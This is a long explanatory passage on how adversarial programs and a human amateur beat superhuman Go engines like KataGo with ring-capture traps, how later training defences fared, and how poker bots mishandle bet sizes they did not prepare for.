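Tests of newer models have mostly used familiar positions. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play whole games without a list of legal moves, and Gemini 3 Pro came first. To test adaptability, they added games from 20 openings, but these were the most popular two-move openings on Lichess. Nobody appears to have published results for late-2026 models on random boards, so it is unclear whether they would make legal moves there as reliably as they do in ordinary games, where they almost never make illegal ones.

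## How can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

Researchers have found chess positions that strong engines misjudge, but few ways to force an engine into one during a game. In Go, they have found a method that works almost every time. In 2022, a team trained a program that plays about as well as a beginner but beats KataGo, which is far stronger than any human. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, then learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

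### How capture works in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

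A group is permanently safe if it has two eyes, meaning two separate empty points that it encloses. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone in either would have no liberties, and the rules normally forbid such a move unless it captures something. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins. White gets a few extra points for moving second (6.5 in the experiments below).

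*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) notes that counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning. Go therefore has no equivalent of Shannon's formula for chess, and programs depend heavily on what their networks have learned.

In this part of a board, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
. O O . O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X O
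O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The 16 black stones form a ring around eight white ones. The ring's only liberty is the gap in the top row. White can capture all 16 stones by playing there, unless Black moves first and saves the ring by playing in the centre, which captures the eight white stones. The attack on KataGo creates larger and less obvious versions of this position, in which KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving its ring.

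### Training an opponent for one program

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and researchers still use it to analyse games, as in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026). Like AlphaZero, it learned through self-play and chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at about 128 visits a move. With 512 visits, it is more than 600 rating points above the best human.

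The project began with a position the team built by hand. Gleave told Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, that KataGo misjudged it so badly that the team became convinced the program had major blind spots. In one such position, Black can always win with a simple strategy of connecting two black groups whenever White plays between them. KataGo, playing against itself, lost as Black 40 percent of the time. No normal game would lead to that board, so the team trained an adversarial policy, a player whose only purpose is to beat one particular program.

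This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its network started with random weights, so it would have lost every game to the full program. The team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, the team gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits a move. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use the network's weights.

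The adversary also needed a different kind of search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary instead used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns and its own network for its own turns. Each possible move therefore gets roughly this value:

value of a move = sum over all replies of (KataGo's probability for the reply × value after the reply)

A trap can therefore score highly even if one reply refutes it, as long as KataGo's network gives that reply a low probability. Joshi's search for odds games in chess similarly exploits likely mistakes. But the adversary's predictions are imperfect because they leave out KataGo's search. Simulating that search makes the adversary stronger, but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

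Training the adversary took as much computation as a single V100, an older data-centre chip, can do in about 2,220 days. That is 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played about 1 million games in training, under 2 percent of KataGo's 57 million. Its share of computation is larger than its share of games because KataGo searched so much in the adversary's later games.

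### The pass attack and the dispute over scoring

The first adversary the team trained won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, much as the Go program of Timbers and colleagues beat its opponent. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, placed a few stones there and passed. When KataGo passed too, the game ended and KataGo lost.

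The adversary won because of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard way of scoring computer Go. An empty area counts for a player only if all the stones bordering it are that player's colour. The adversary's corner met this condition. Most of KataGo's empty area also bordered the adversary's scattered stones, so it counted for neither player.

This adversary was trained with only 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of about 134 points, but it lost by about 86 one move later. The attack no longer worked once KataGo used a little search, at 32 visits a move.

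Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games, since people would have removed the scattered stones as dead. In a Reddit thread started by xutw21, Pelrine, who later joined the team, argued that the team had tested KataGo under rules that required it to capture such stones, although it had trained under rules that did not.

Gleave replied in xutw21's thread that the team had not changed the scoring. KataGo's version of the rules automatically removes stones only if they could not survive even when their owner made any number of moves in a row, and this was not true of the scattered stones. The team had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass sooner for the convenience of human opponents. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) add in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in model of how people play, so it was largely luck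 that the attack failed under human rules.

Gleave's reply answers the charge that the team changed the rules. But the attack shows little about how well KataGo judges a fight between groups of stones, and KataGo can defeat it with a few dozen visits of search. The team then programmed KataGo not to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The team trained a new adversary against it and found an attack that captures a large group of KataGo's stones, so it doesn't depend on scoring.

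### The cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo had Black and searched with 1,600 visits a move:

1. The adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10.
2. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. It served as bait for KataGo to surround.
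3. Elsewhere, the adversary played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
4. From move 74, the adversary began to surround the black stones around the bait. This took more than 100 moves, during which KataGo's stones joined up into a ring.
5. On move 189, the adversary closed the last way out. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found.

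The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

KataGo's large lead may have helped the adversary. The team suspects that KataGo ignored many of the moves around the ring because it was already so strong in that area. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until late in the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

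### Why does the network misjudge rings?

Wu proposed the leading explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, and each layer combines information from a point and the points right next to it, so information about a distant liberty has to travel from stone to stone, one step per layer.

In a line of stones, this makes liberties simple to count. Each stone receives one count from its left and another from its right, and adds both to its own. But in a ring, left and right lead to the same stones. In the diagram above, the middle stone of the bottom row would receive a count of one from each side, for a total of two, although the ring has only one liberty. If the counts keep going round, the total keeps rising, and a ring about to be captured looks very safe.

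To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 normal games, so learning a more complicated method would have helped the network little in self-play.

Experiments support the idea that the ring itself causes the error. Wu found that the misjudgement went away when he broke the ring but kept the other tactical features of the position. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a real game position, which broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the safety or liberties of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

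These tests do not show that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes, and he put his own confidence at just over 70 percent. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also reports that cyclic attacks work on a Go program built on a transformer, which has no convolutional layers, so the weakness can't depend on convolution alone. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu instead emphasised the lack of training data, because self-play produces too few rings for a network to learn the many kinds of fights around them. Large rings are therefore out-of-distribution positions that an opponent can create on purpose.

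### Does more search stop the attack?

The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo as it was in 2022, before Wu began adding ring positions to its training. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

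The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but the drop from 97 percent is too large for that. Search therefore helps, but ten million visits per move is impractical, taking more than an hour even on a high-end home computer.

More search also helped KataGo in individual positions, though not in all of them. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary and picked the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

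The adversary then learned to set deeper traps by training against more search. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The team also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits a move, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits.

A superhuman program can miss a capture only eight moves away if its network wrongly rates the ring as safe. The network will then probably give the saving move a low probability and score the positions just before the capture as wins, so little directs the search toward the danger until it happens to reach the capture itself.

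### Other programs and human opponents

The team tried the adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero developed, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs, so these low win rates may understate their weakness. When Wu tested both programs by hand, they misjudged ring positions as badly as KataGo did. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat other strong programs, including FineArt and Sai.

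The adversary plays badly against people. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games on the KGS Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Even against people, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, but the team doubts that a better model of human play would have helped much.

The adversary loses to beginners because it gives up most of the board to prepare its trap. The sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go* include four that it lost to KataGo with search, by between 127.5 and 282.5 points. A player can escape the trap without understanding it. An early, weak version of KataGo resisted one form of the attack better than later versions did, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some happened to save the group.

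Pelrine could combine the trap with good play on the rest of the board. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. He studied the adversary's games and then played without help from a computer:

- He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS at the time.
- He also beat it after giving it a head start of three, five and nine stones. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent.
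- He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits a move.

In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had set the bait by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones.

### Adding stones that hardly matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors without playing against the program. They took positions from existing games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, mostly in areas that one player already controlled. If V is the chance of winning, as estimated by KataGo with 800 visits, each added stone had to satisfy

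|V before − V after| ≤ 0.1

The test succeeded if the program chose a good move in the original position but, after the addition, a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the researchers found at least one such position.

| KataGo's visits | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
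| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58 percent as the rate of losing moves at 50 visits, but its table lists that figure for wrong evaluations. These rates don't mean that a random extra stone would usually mislead KataGo, because there were about 600,000 altered positions per game on average.

Many of the errors were obvious to people. Three amateurs checked 100 examples and quickly agreed in 90 percent of cases that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised all the losing moves that programs made without search and 70 percent of those made with search.

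The researchers traced many of the errors to the networks' reliance on the most recent move. KataGo's network takes the last few moves as input, and a pointless stone can keep it from responding to an urgent fight. When they averaged the network's output over two orders of the recent moves, the attack's success rate against KataGo without search fell from 84 to 58 percent with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 percent with up to two.

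An opponent could not use this method in a game, because each altered history includes a pointless move or a pass by KataGo. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot steer a program into these positions. They in turn criticise the pass attack, because KataGo wins those games once the dead stones are removed.

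### How did Kasparov's task differ?

Kasparov had much less access to Deep Blue in 1996 than the adversary and Pelrine had to KataGo. He could observe only the moves that Deep Blue played against him. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its reply to any move, and the copy it played against never changed. Pelrine could study the adversary's winning games, and anyone can download KataGo for free.

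He also had far fewer chances to experiment. He had played Deep Blue five times before the last game, while the adversary played KataGo about a million times. Ordinary play may not reveal such a weakness even over several years. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its misjudgement of rings before their program did.

One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected that such an attack hardly counts as a human victory. The commenter doubted that someone who queried a simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times and trained a program to beat it would really be beating Carlsen. The objection applies to how the team found the weakness, but Pelrine's games show that a person can then exploit it without a computer.

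The adversary and Kasparov differed most in how reliably they could reach a bad position for the program. The team examined ten games that the adversary had lost, and even in those KataGo had formed a ring or was one stone short of one. Surrounding a dead group is normally good play in Go, so KataGo built much of the ring itself. Kasparov got the closed position he wanted in game 6, but in game 5 Deep Blue steered the opening towards open lines. He also had to avoid falling behind, since losing a few pieces would have decided the game. The adversary could fall more than 100 points behind and still win, because capturing the ring changed the score by even more.

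## Can training remove such failures?

Once the cyclic attack became public, KataGo's developer, David Wu, could add the positions it exploits to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Several of them had worked on the original attack. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defending against attacks because KataGo is far stronger than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and people can easily teach a novice to stop the cyclic attack.

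The team first ran the original adversary against each defended program, then trained new adversaries to beat that program. The table gives the highest win rate a new adversary reached when the defended program used 65,536 visits a move. Against the undefended program, the original adversary won 97 percent of its games at 4,096 visits a move.

| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate | New adversary's compute | Defended program's compute |
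|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 0% | 56% | 3,671 | 41,511 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 2,632 | 563 |

Compute is measured in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one V100 chip running for a day. It includes the training of any earlier program that the new one started from.

### Starting games from chosen positions

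Before anyone discovered the cyclic attack, Wu already had a way to train KataGo on positions that its own moves rarely lead to. KataGo starts some of its self-play games from custom positions, and by the time of the study these games made up 14 percent of the total. Some of the positions contain tricky opening patterns, such as a corner sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. The custom positions also help KataGo analyse human games, which often contain moves that it would not play.

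If KataGo wrongly rates a ring as safe in one of these games, the other side may capture the ring, and the network then learns to give similar positions a lower score.

In December 2022 Wu added positions based on the cyclic attack to KataGo's training. At first 0.08 percent of self-play games started from them. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other rings that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's website counted about 408,000 new training games in one week of 2026, so even 0.08 percent would be about 330 games a week.

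KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a defended version from May 2023, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with later versions:

| KataGo version | Win rate of the adversary trained to beat it, at 4,096 visits | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | 2,223 |
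| May 2023 | 47% | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 4,476 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 3,671 |

In February 2024, between the last two versions, Wu added positions from two of the new attacks, and the December adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 3 percent. But the team then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7 percent of the compute that had gone into KataGo, and it beat the new version. It also beat the December 2023 version, so Wu's new positions had left an older weakness in place.

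Extra search helped KataGo only somewhat. When the May 2024 version searched 16 times as much, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 75 to 56 percent.

The defence did make KataGo harder to attack. *Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks took more compute to find than the attack on the undefended program. The December adversary also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the team suspects that fewer shapes worked than before.

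### A trap without a ring

One new adversary found a different kind of weakness. The team started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, which left it freer to explore. It won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits, although that version is superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 1,865 GPU-days, or 6 percent of what KataGo's training took.

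The trap depends on superko, a rule against moves that recreate an earlier board position. Without some such rule, a game could go on forever. The trap works as follows:

1. KataGo places a stone next to another of its stones, although the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones with a single stone, which helps bring one of its dead groups back to life.
3. KataGo would now like to capture that single stone. This would restore the board as it was before step 1, so superko forbids it.

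Tseng and colleagues call this the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. The gift would not help KataGo even without superko. The network had the information it needed to avoid the trap, because it trained under superko rules and has an input that marks the moves they forbid.

More search protects KataGo from the gift attack better than from the strongest cyclic attacks. Training also stopped this version of the gift attack. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

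### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence automates the contest between Wu and the attackers. The team started with the 2022 KataGo and the original adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. KataGo trained on new games, 82 percent of them against itself and 18 percent against a fixed copy of the latest adversary.
2. The adversary trained against the improved KataGo until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or the team stopped the run to save compute.

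KataGo therefore met the attack in a far larger share of its games than in Wu's training run. In each round it quickly learned to beat the current adversary more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits. The final version also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds.

The ninth adversary trained after KataGo's last defence step, so KataGo never trained against it. It won 59 percent of its games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. A tenth round would probably have stopped this adversary, but the attacker could then have trained again.

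The nine defence steps took 282 GPU-days in total, and the nine attack steps took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Finding a new attack therefore took far more compute than training KataGo to stop a known one. The compute needed for the attacks limited how many rounds the team could run, and so how many kinds of attack KataGo could learn from.

The team also trained two adversaries against only the final version, as an outsider might. Both did well at 512 visits but poorly when KataGo searched more:

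| Adversary | Compute | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" | 1,401 | 81% | 4% |
| "Stall" | 2,434 | 91% | 5% |

The atari adversary takes its name from the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo builds a ring with small gaps. These gaps are normally harmless, because if the adversary plays on one point of a gap, KataGo can play on the other and keep the ring connected. Finally, the adversary threatens to cut through a gap. KataGo fills it, which uses up the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari.

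In the games where KataGo used 512 visits, the adversaries used 600. This extra search doesn't explain their success, because the atari, stall and gift adversaries still won between 13 and 29 percent of games without searching at all.

The ninth adversary's results show that the final KataGo is not safe even with a lot of search, despite the low win rates at 4,096 visits. A better attack may also exist even when an adversary has stopped improving in training. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned a method that worked against much more search.

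The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. With 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66 percent of its games to the 2022 version it had started from. The team estimated the difference at 107 rating points, but the final version was still far stronger than any human.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that the convolutional network causes the error. If so, replacing it should help. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, in this case two points by two, and each layer can combine information from any of the patches.

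Tseng and colleagues trained such a network through self-play, enlarging it from 4 layers to 8 and then 16. It never trained on games by convolutional programs, so it could not have copied their errors. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional. It won two of three games against professionals and reached ninth place on the KGS Go server.

The original adversary, which loses to human beginners, won 2.5 percent of its games against this program at 512 visits without further training. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also did very well against a small convolutional network that the team had trained in much the same way, so its attack does not depend on the transformer design.

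The attack used a lot of compute relative to the program it beat, which took only 563 GPU-days to train. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence that attacks need little compute.

A deeper transformer might do better, but the 16-layer network also misjudged a ring that the team built by hand on an 11 by 11 board, where a program has much less to take into account.

Ju and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the cyclic attack's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. But they tested this on positions from the original attack, and defences that completely stopped the original adversary have failed against new ones.

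### Why can a defence fail against a new variant?

Tseng and colleagues trained 15 adversaries, including one from each of the nine rounds, and 14 of them attack rings. The rings differ in size and position, and especially in the stones inside them. The second adversary in the nine rounds built a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth used a small diamond of stones. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defence is always to capture the inner group before the opponent captures the ring.

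KataGo evidently did not learn this general rule. The games from all earlier rounds stayed in its training data, and it still beat the earlier adversaries, so forgetting can't explain the failure.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview, Wu says that people often understand the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of many different cases. The right move can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, the size of their eyes and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Suppose that rings differ in only six such features, with four possibilities for each. That already gives

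4⁶ = 4,096 kinds of ring

Suppose training has taught the network to judge 99 percent of these kinds correctly. It would still misjudge about 41 of them, and an adversary needs to find only one of those and build it in every game. A new adversary can therefore win most of its games even when the network's average accuracy is excellent.

These numbers are invented, but they fit what Wu reports. He says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that a large enough ring with the right combination of features can still fool it.

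### Do the newest versions resist?

Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's newest networks against newly trained adversaries, so it is unclear whether these networks resist cyclic attacks. They have changed considerably since the 2024 study. According to KataGo's website, version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than all of KataGo's earlier networks. The main training run began switching its self-play to transformers in late August, and the strongest network on the site is now a transformer.

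The study's results give some reason to doubt that this change is enough. But the transformer in the study was much weaker than KataGo's new ones and had no ring positions added to its training, so its failure does not settle the question.

Ke Jie, a former world number one, said in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that this works even when the program starts with nine extra stones. The report doesn't name a recent network or describe a particular game. Kellin Pelrine had already beaten a version of KataGo that also had nine extra stones, so Ke may have been referring to those results.

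### Is this a shortage of training data?

One view is that KataGo hasn't trained on enough kinds of ring. The best evidence for this is that a little training stops each known attack. When Wu added positions from the new attacks in 2024, the December adversary's win rate also fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first additions.

Training can help with very strange positions too. Wu describes a famous whole-board problem from the early 1700s in which a huge group is one move from capture, but the opponent can't safely capture it yet. Ordinary Go programs misjudge the position badly. Wu trained a network on games that all started from it, and within a week the network had found promising moves that he had not seen in human analysis. However, it had only this one starting position to learn.

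On this view, the nine rounds failed because they included too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection might fully protect a Go program, and suggest looking for ways to find attacks that need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a program fails and does not require training an opponent. Another option is to train a program against many different players instead of only itself, so that it might discover such attacks during training. Tseng and colleagues did not test either approach.

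The opposing view is that methods for raising average strength do not reliably improve the worst case. The most direct evidence comes from the study's transformer, which became stronger in ordinary games as it trained but also lost more often to the original adversary. The same happened with the small convolutional network. Ordinary self-play made both programs more vulnerable, probably by teaching them patterns that usually work but fail on rings.

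The second defence made KataGo less vulnerable to known attacks but weaker in ordinary games, so resistance to attack and playing strength can compete in practice. They need not conflict in principle, because a perfect player would be as strong as possible and impossible to exploit.

Another method might be to let the program keep learning while an opponent looks for a weakness. All the adversaries in the study trained against fixed copies of the program. Deep Blue's team, by contrast, could change its evaluation function between games, and Crafty adjusted its opening book after losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest such defences for Go but did not test them.

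There is strong evidence so far that neither ordinary self-play nor adding a small number of positions is enough. There is much less evidence about training on a far larger variety of attacks. If such training works, successful new adversaries should need steadily more compute relative to the program they beat. This has not yet happened in KataGo's main training run. The adversaries' compute was 10 percent of KataGo's in June 2022, 13 percent in both May and December 2023, and 9 percent in May 2024. The comparison is rough because the adversaries' win rates differed, but the last one won more often than the two before it and used relatively less compute.

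## How do poker programs answer bets they did not prepare for?

Unfamiliar situations are easier to identify precisely in poker than in Go. Many poker programs prepared for only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot or the whole pot (the pot being the chips already at stake), so a bet in between was unfamiliar to them.

Most research uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four betting rounds. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. In the usual research version, both players start each hand with 20,000 chips and can bet almost any whole number of them, so the game has about 10^161 decision points.

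Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider 50 mbb a good winning margin.

### Treating a bet as a nearby one

For years, the best programs solved a simplified game that allowed only a few bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. Each program played this game against itself and gradually shifted towards the actions that would have earned more. Its average strategy approached one that no opponent could beat, but only in the simplified game.

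When an opponent made a bet the program had not prepared for, the program treated it as a nearby prepared bet. This does little harm when the two bets are close in size. According to *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013), there is little benefit in distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when a player has $20,000. But the prepared sizes could be far apart.

The simplest method treats a bet as the prepared size closest to it by ratio. Suppose the program has prepared for bets of $10 and $1,000. The border between them is √(10 × 1,000) = $100, so the program answers a bet of $90 as if it were $10. An opponent can therefore bet $90 with good hands and $10 with bad ones, and get the same response to both.

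In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron built a player that exploited this without looking at its cards. It first made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized, so the real pot became much bigger than the program's strategy assumed. It then made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in (a bet of all one's chips). The program folded too often, and the player won $27 a hand in a game where always folding would lose $1.50 a hand.

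The same player lost $5.66 a hand when the program chose at random between the two neighbouring sizes, with the closer one more likely. A subtler opponent, which only made its bets larger with good hands and smaller with bad ones, still won $1.50 a hand against the random method, down from $5.42.

### The pseudo-harmonic rule

Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, proposed a better way to set the probabilities. Let A and B be the prepared sizes on either side of the actual bet x, all as fractions of the pot. Their pseudo-harmonic rule is

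chance of treating x as A = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

If the program has prepared for half the pot and the whole pot, and the opponent bets three quarters of it, this gives

(0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75) ≈ 0.43

The program therefore treats the bet as half the pot 43 percent of the time and as the whole pot 57 percent of the time.

The rule comes from simplified poker games. In one of them, the bettor has either a certain winner or a certain loser, and the other player can't tell which. A bluff of x risks x to win a pot of 1, so it breaks even when the other player calls with probability 1/(1 + x). The right probability is 2/3 against a half-pot bet, 1/2 against a pot-sized bet and 4/7 against a three-quarter bet. The exact chances under the rule are 3/7 and 4/7, which give

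3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7

So the program calls exactly as often as it should in this simple game. But in real poker, play often continues after the call, and the program then has the wrong pot size.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips and each player has 275 left. The opponent bets 75, the program calls, and the opponent goes all-in in the next round. If the program calls again, the final pot will be 650 chips regardless of how it treated the first bet. The table shows how often the program would need to win for the second call to break even.

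| First bet | Chance of this treatment | Chips needed to call the all-in bet | Wins needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as 50 | 43% | 225 | 34.6% |
| Actual bet of 75 | never | 200 | 30.8% |
| Treated as 100 | 57% | 175 | 26.9% |

If the program decides by these odds, it will sometimes fold a hand that wins 33 percent of the time, which gives up 0.33 × 650 − 200 = 14.5 chips on average. It will also sometimes call with a hand that wins 29 percent of the time, which loses 11.5 chips on average. The opponent gains from both errors even without knowing how the program treated the bet.

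### Two hands that Claudico folded

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used the pseudo-harmonic rule against four top professionals in 2015. It lost about 92 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand over 80,000 hands. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes two of its worst folds, both of which came after the program treated a bet as a different size.

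In one hand, Claudico had put nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips into the pot but was following a strategy for having put in about 7,000. It needed only about a 25 percent chance of winning to justify a call, and its hand had about a 33 percent chance against the opponent's. If calling meant putting in all its remaining chips, using the 7,000 figure would have raised the required chance to 13,000/40,000, or 32.5 percent, which made the decision look close.

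In the other hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest size Claudico had prepared for. The rule had about a 3 percent chance of treating this raise as a call, but that is what happened. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, thought such errors could add up against people who looked for them. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, apparently considered this the program's biggest weakness. Preparing more bet sizes would narrow the gaps, but each added size makes the simplified game larger and slower to solve.

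### How much could an opponent win?

Nobody can compute exact exploitability (the loss to the best-suited opponent, compared with perfect play) for the full game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built an opponent called local best response. It needs access to the probabilities with which the program acts, much as the Go adversary used KataGo's network. It works as follows:

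1. It starts with every pair of private cards the program could hold. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the program would act this way with those cards, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
2. It estimates the value of each bet it could make, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.
3. It chooses the action with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than folding.

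If there is no earlier bet to match, the value of betting a chips is

f × pot + (1 − f) × (w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a)

Here f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the opponent's chance of beating the hands that the program doesn't fold. This opponent follows the rules of poker, so the best possible opponent against this program could win at least as much on average.

Four leading programs lost between about 3,300 and 5,100 mbb, at least four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. This weakness did not show in the results of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where two of the programs finished second and third and less than 24 mbb separated the players in each match among the top three.

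Unprepared bets did not cause most of these losses, though. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb to an opponent that made only bets the program had prepared for. Lisý and Bowling attribute such losses to grouping similar hands, which makes a program play different cards in the same way.

To separate the two causes, they tested a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only two bets, the size of the pot and all-in:

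| Opponent's bets | How the program treats unprepared bets | Program's loss (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prepared sizes | Does not arise | 90 |
| Many sizes | As the nearest prepared size | at least 2,403 |
| Many sizes | Random choice between neighbouring sizes | at least 1,981 |

This is strong evidence that bets a program did not prepare for can, on their own, cause large losses. The random choice helped a little, but the program still lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand.

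### Solving the rest of the hand again

A program can avoid the misreading by calculating a new response to the actual bet during play. Chess engines calculate their moves this way whenever they leave their opening book, since they can search from the position on the board. A poker program can't search from the visible cards and bets alone, because the best strategy also depends on what the opponent could have gained by acting differently earlier.

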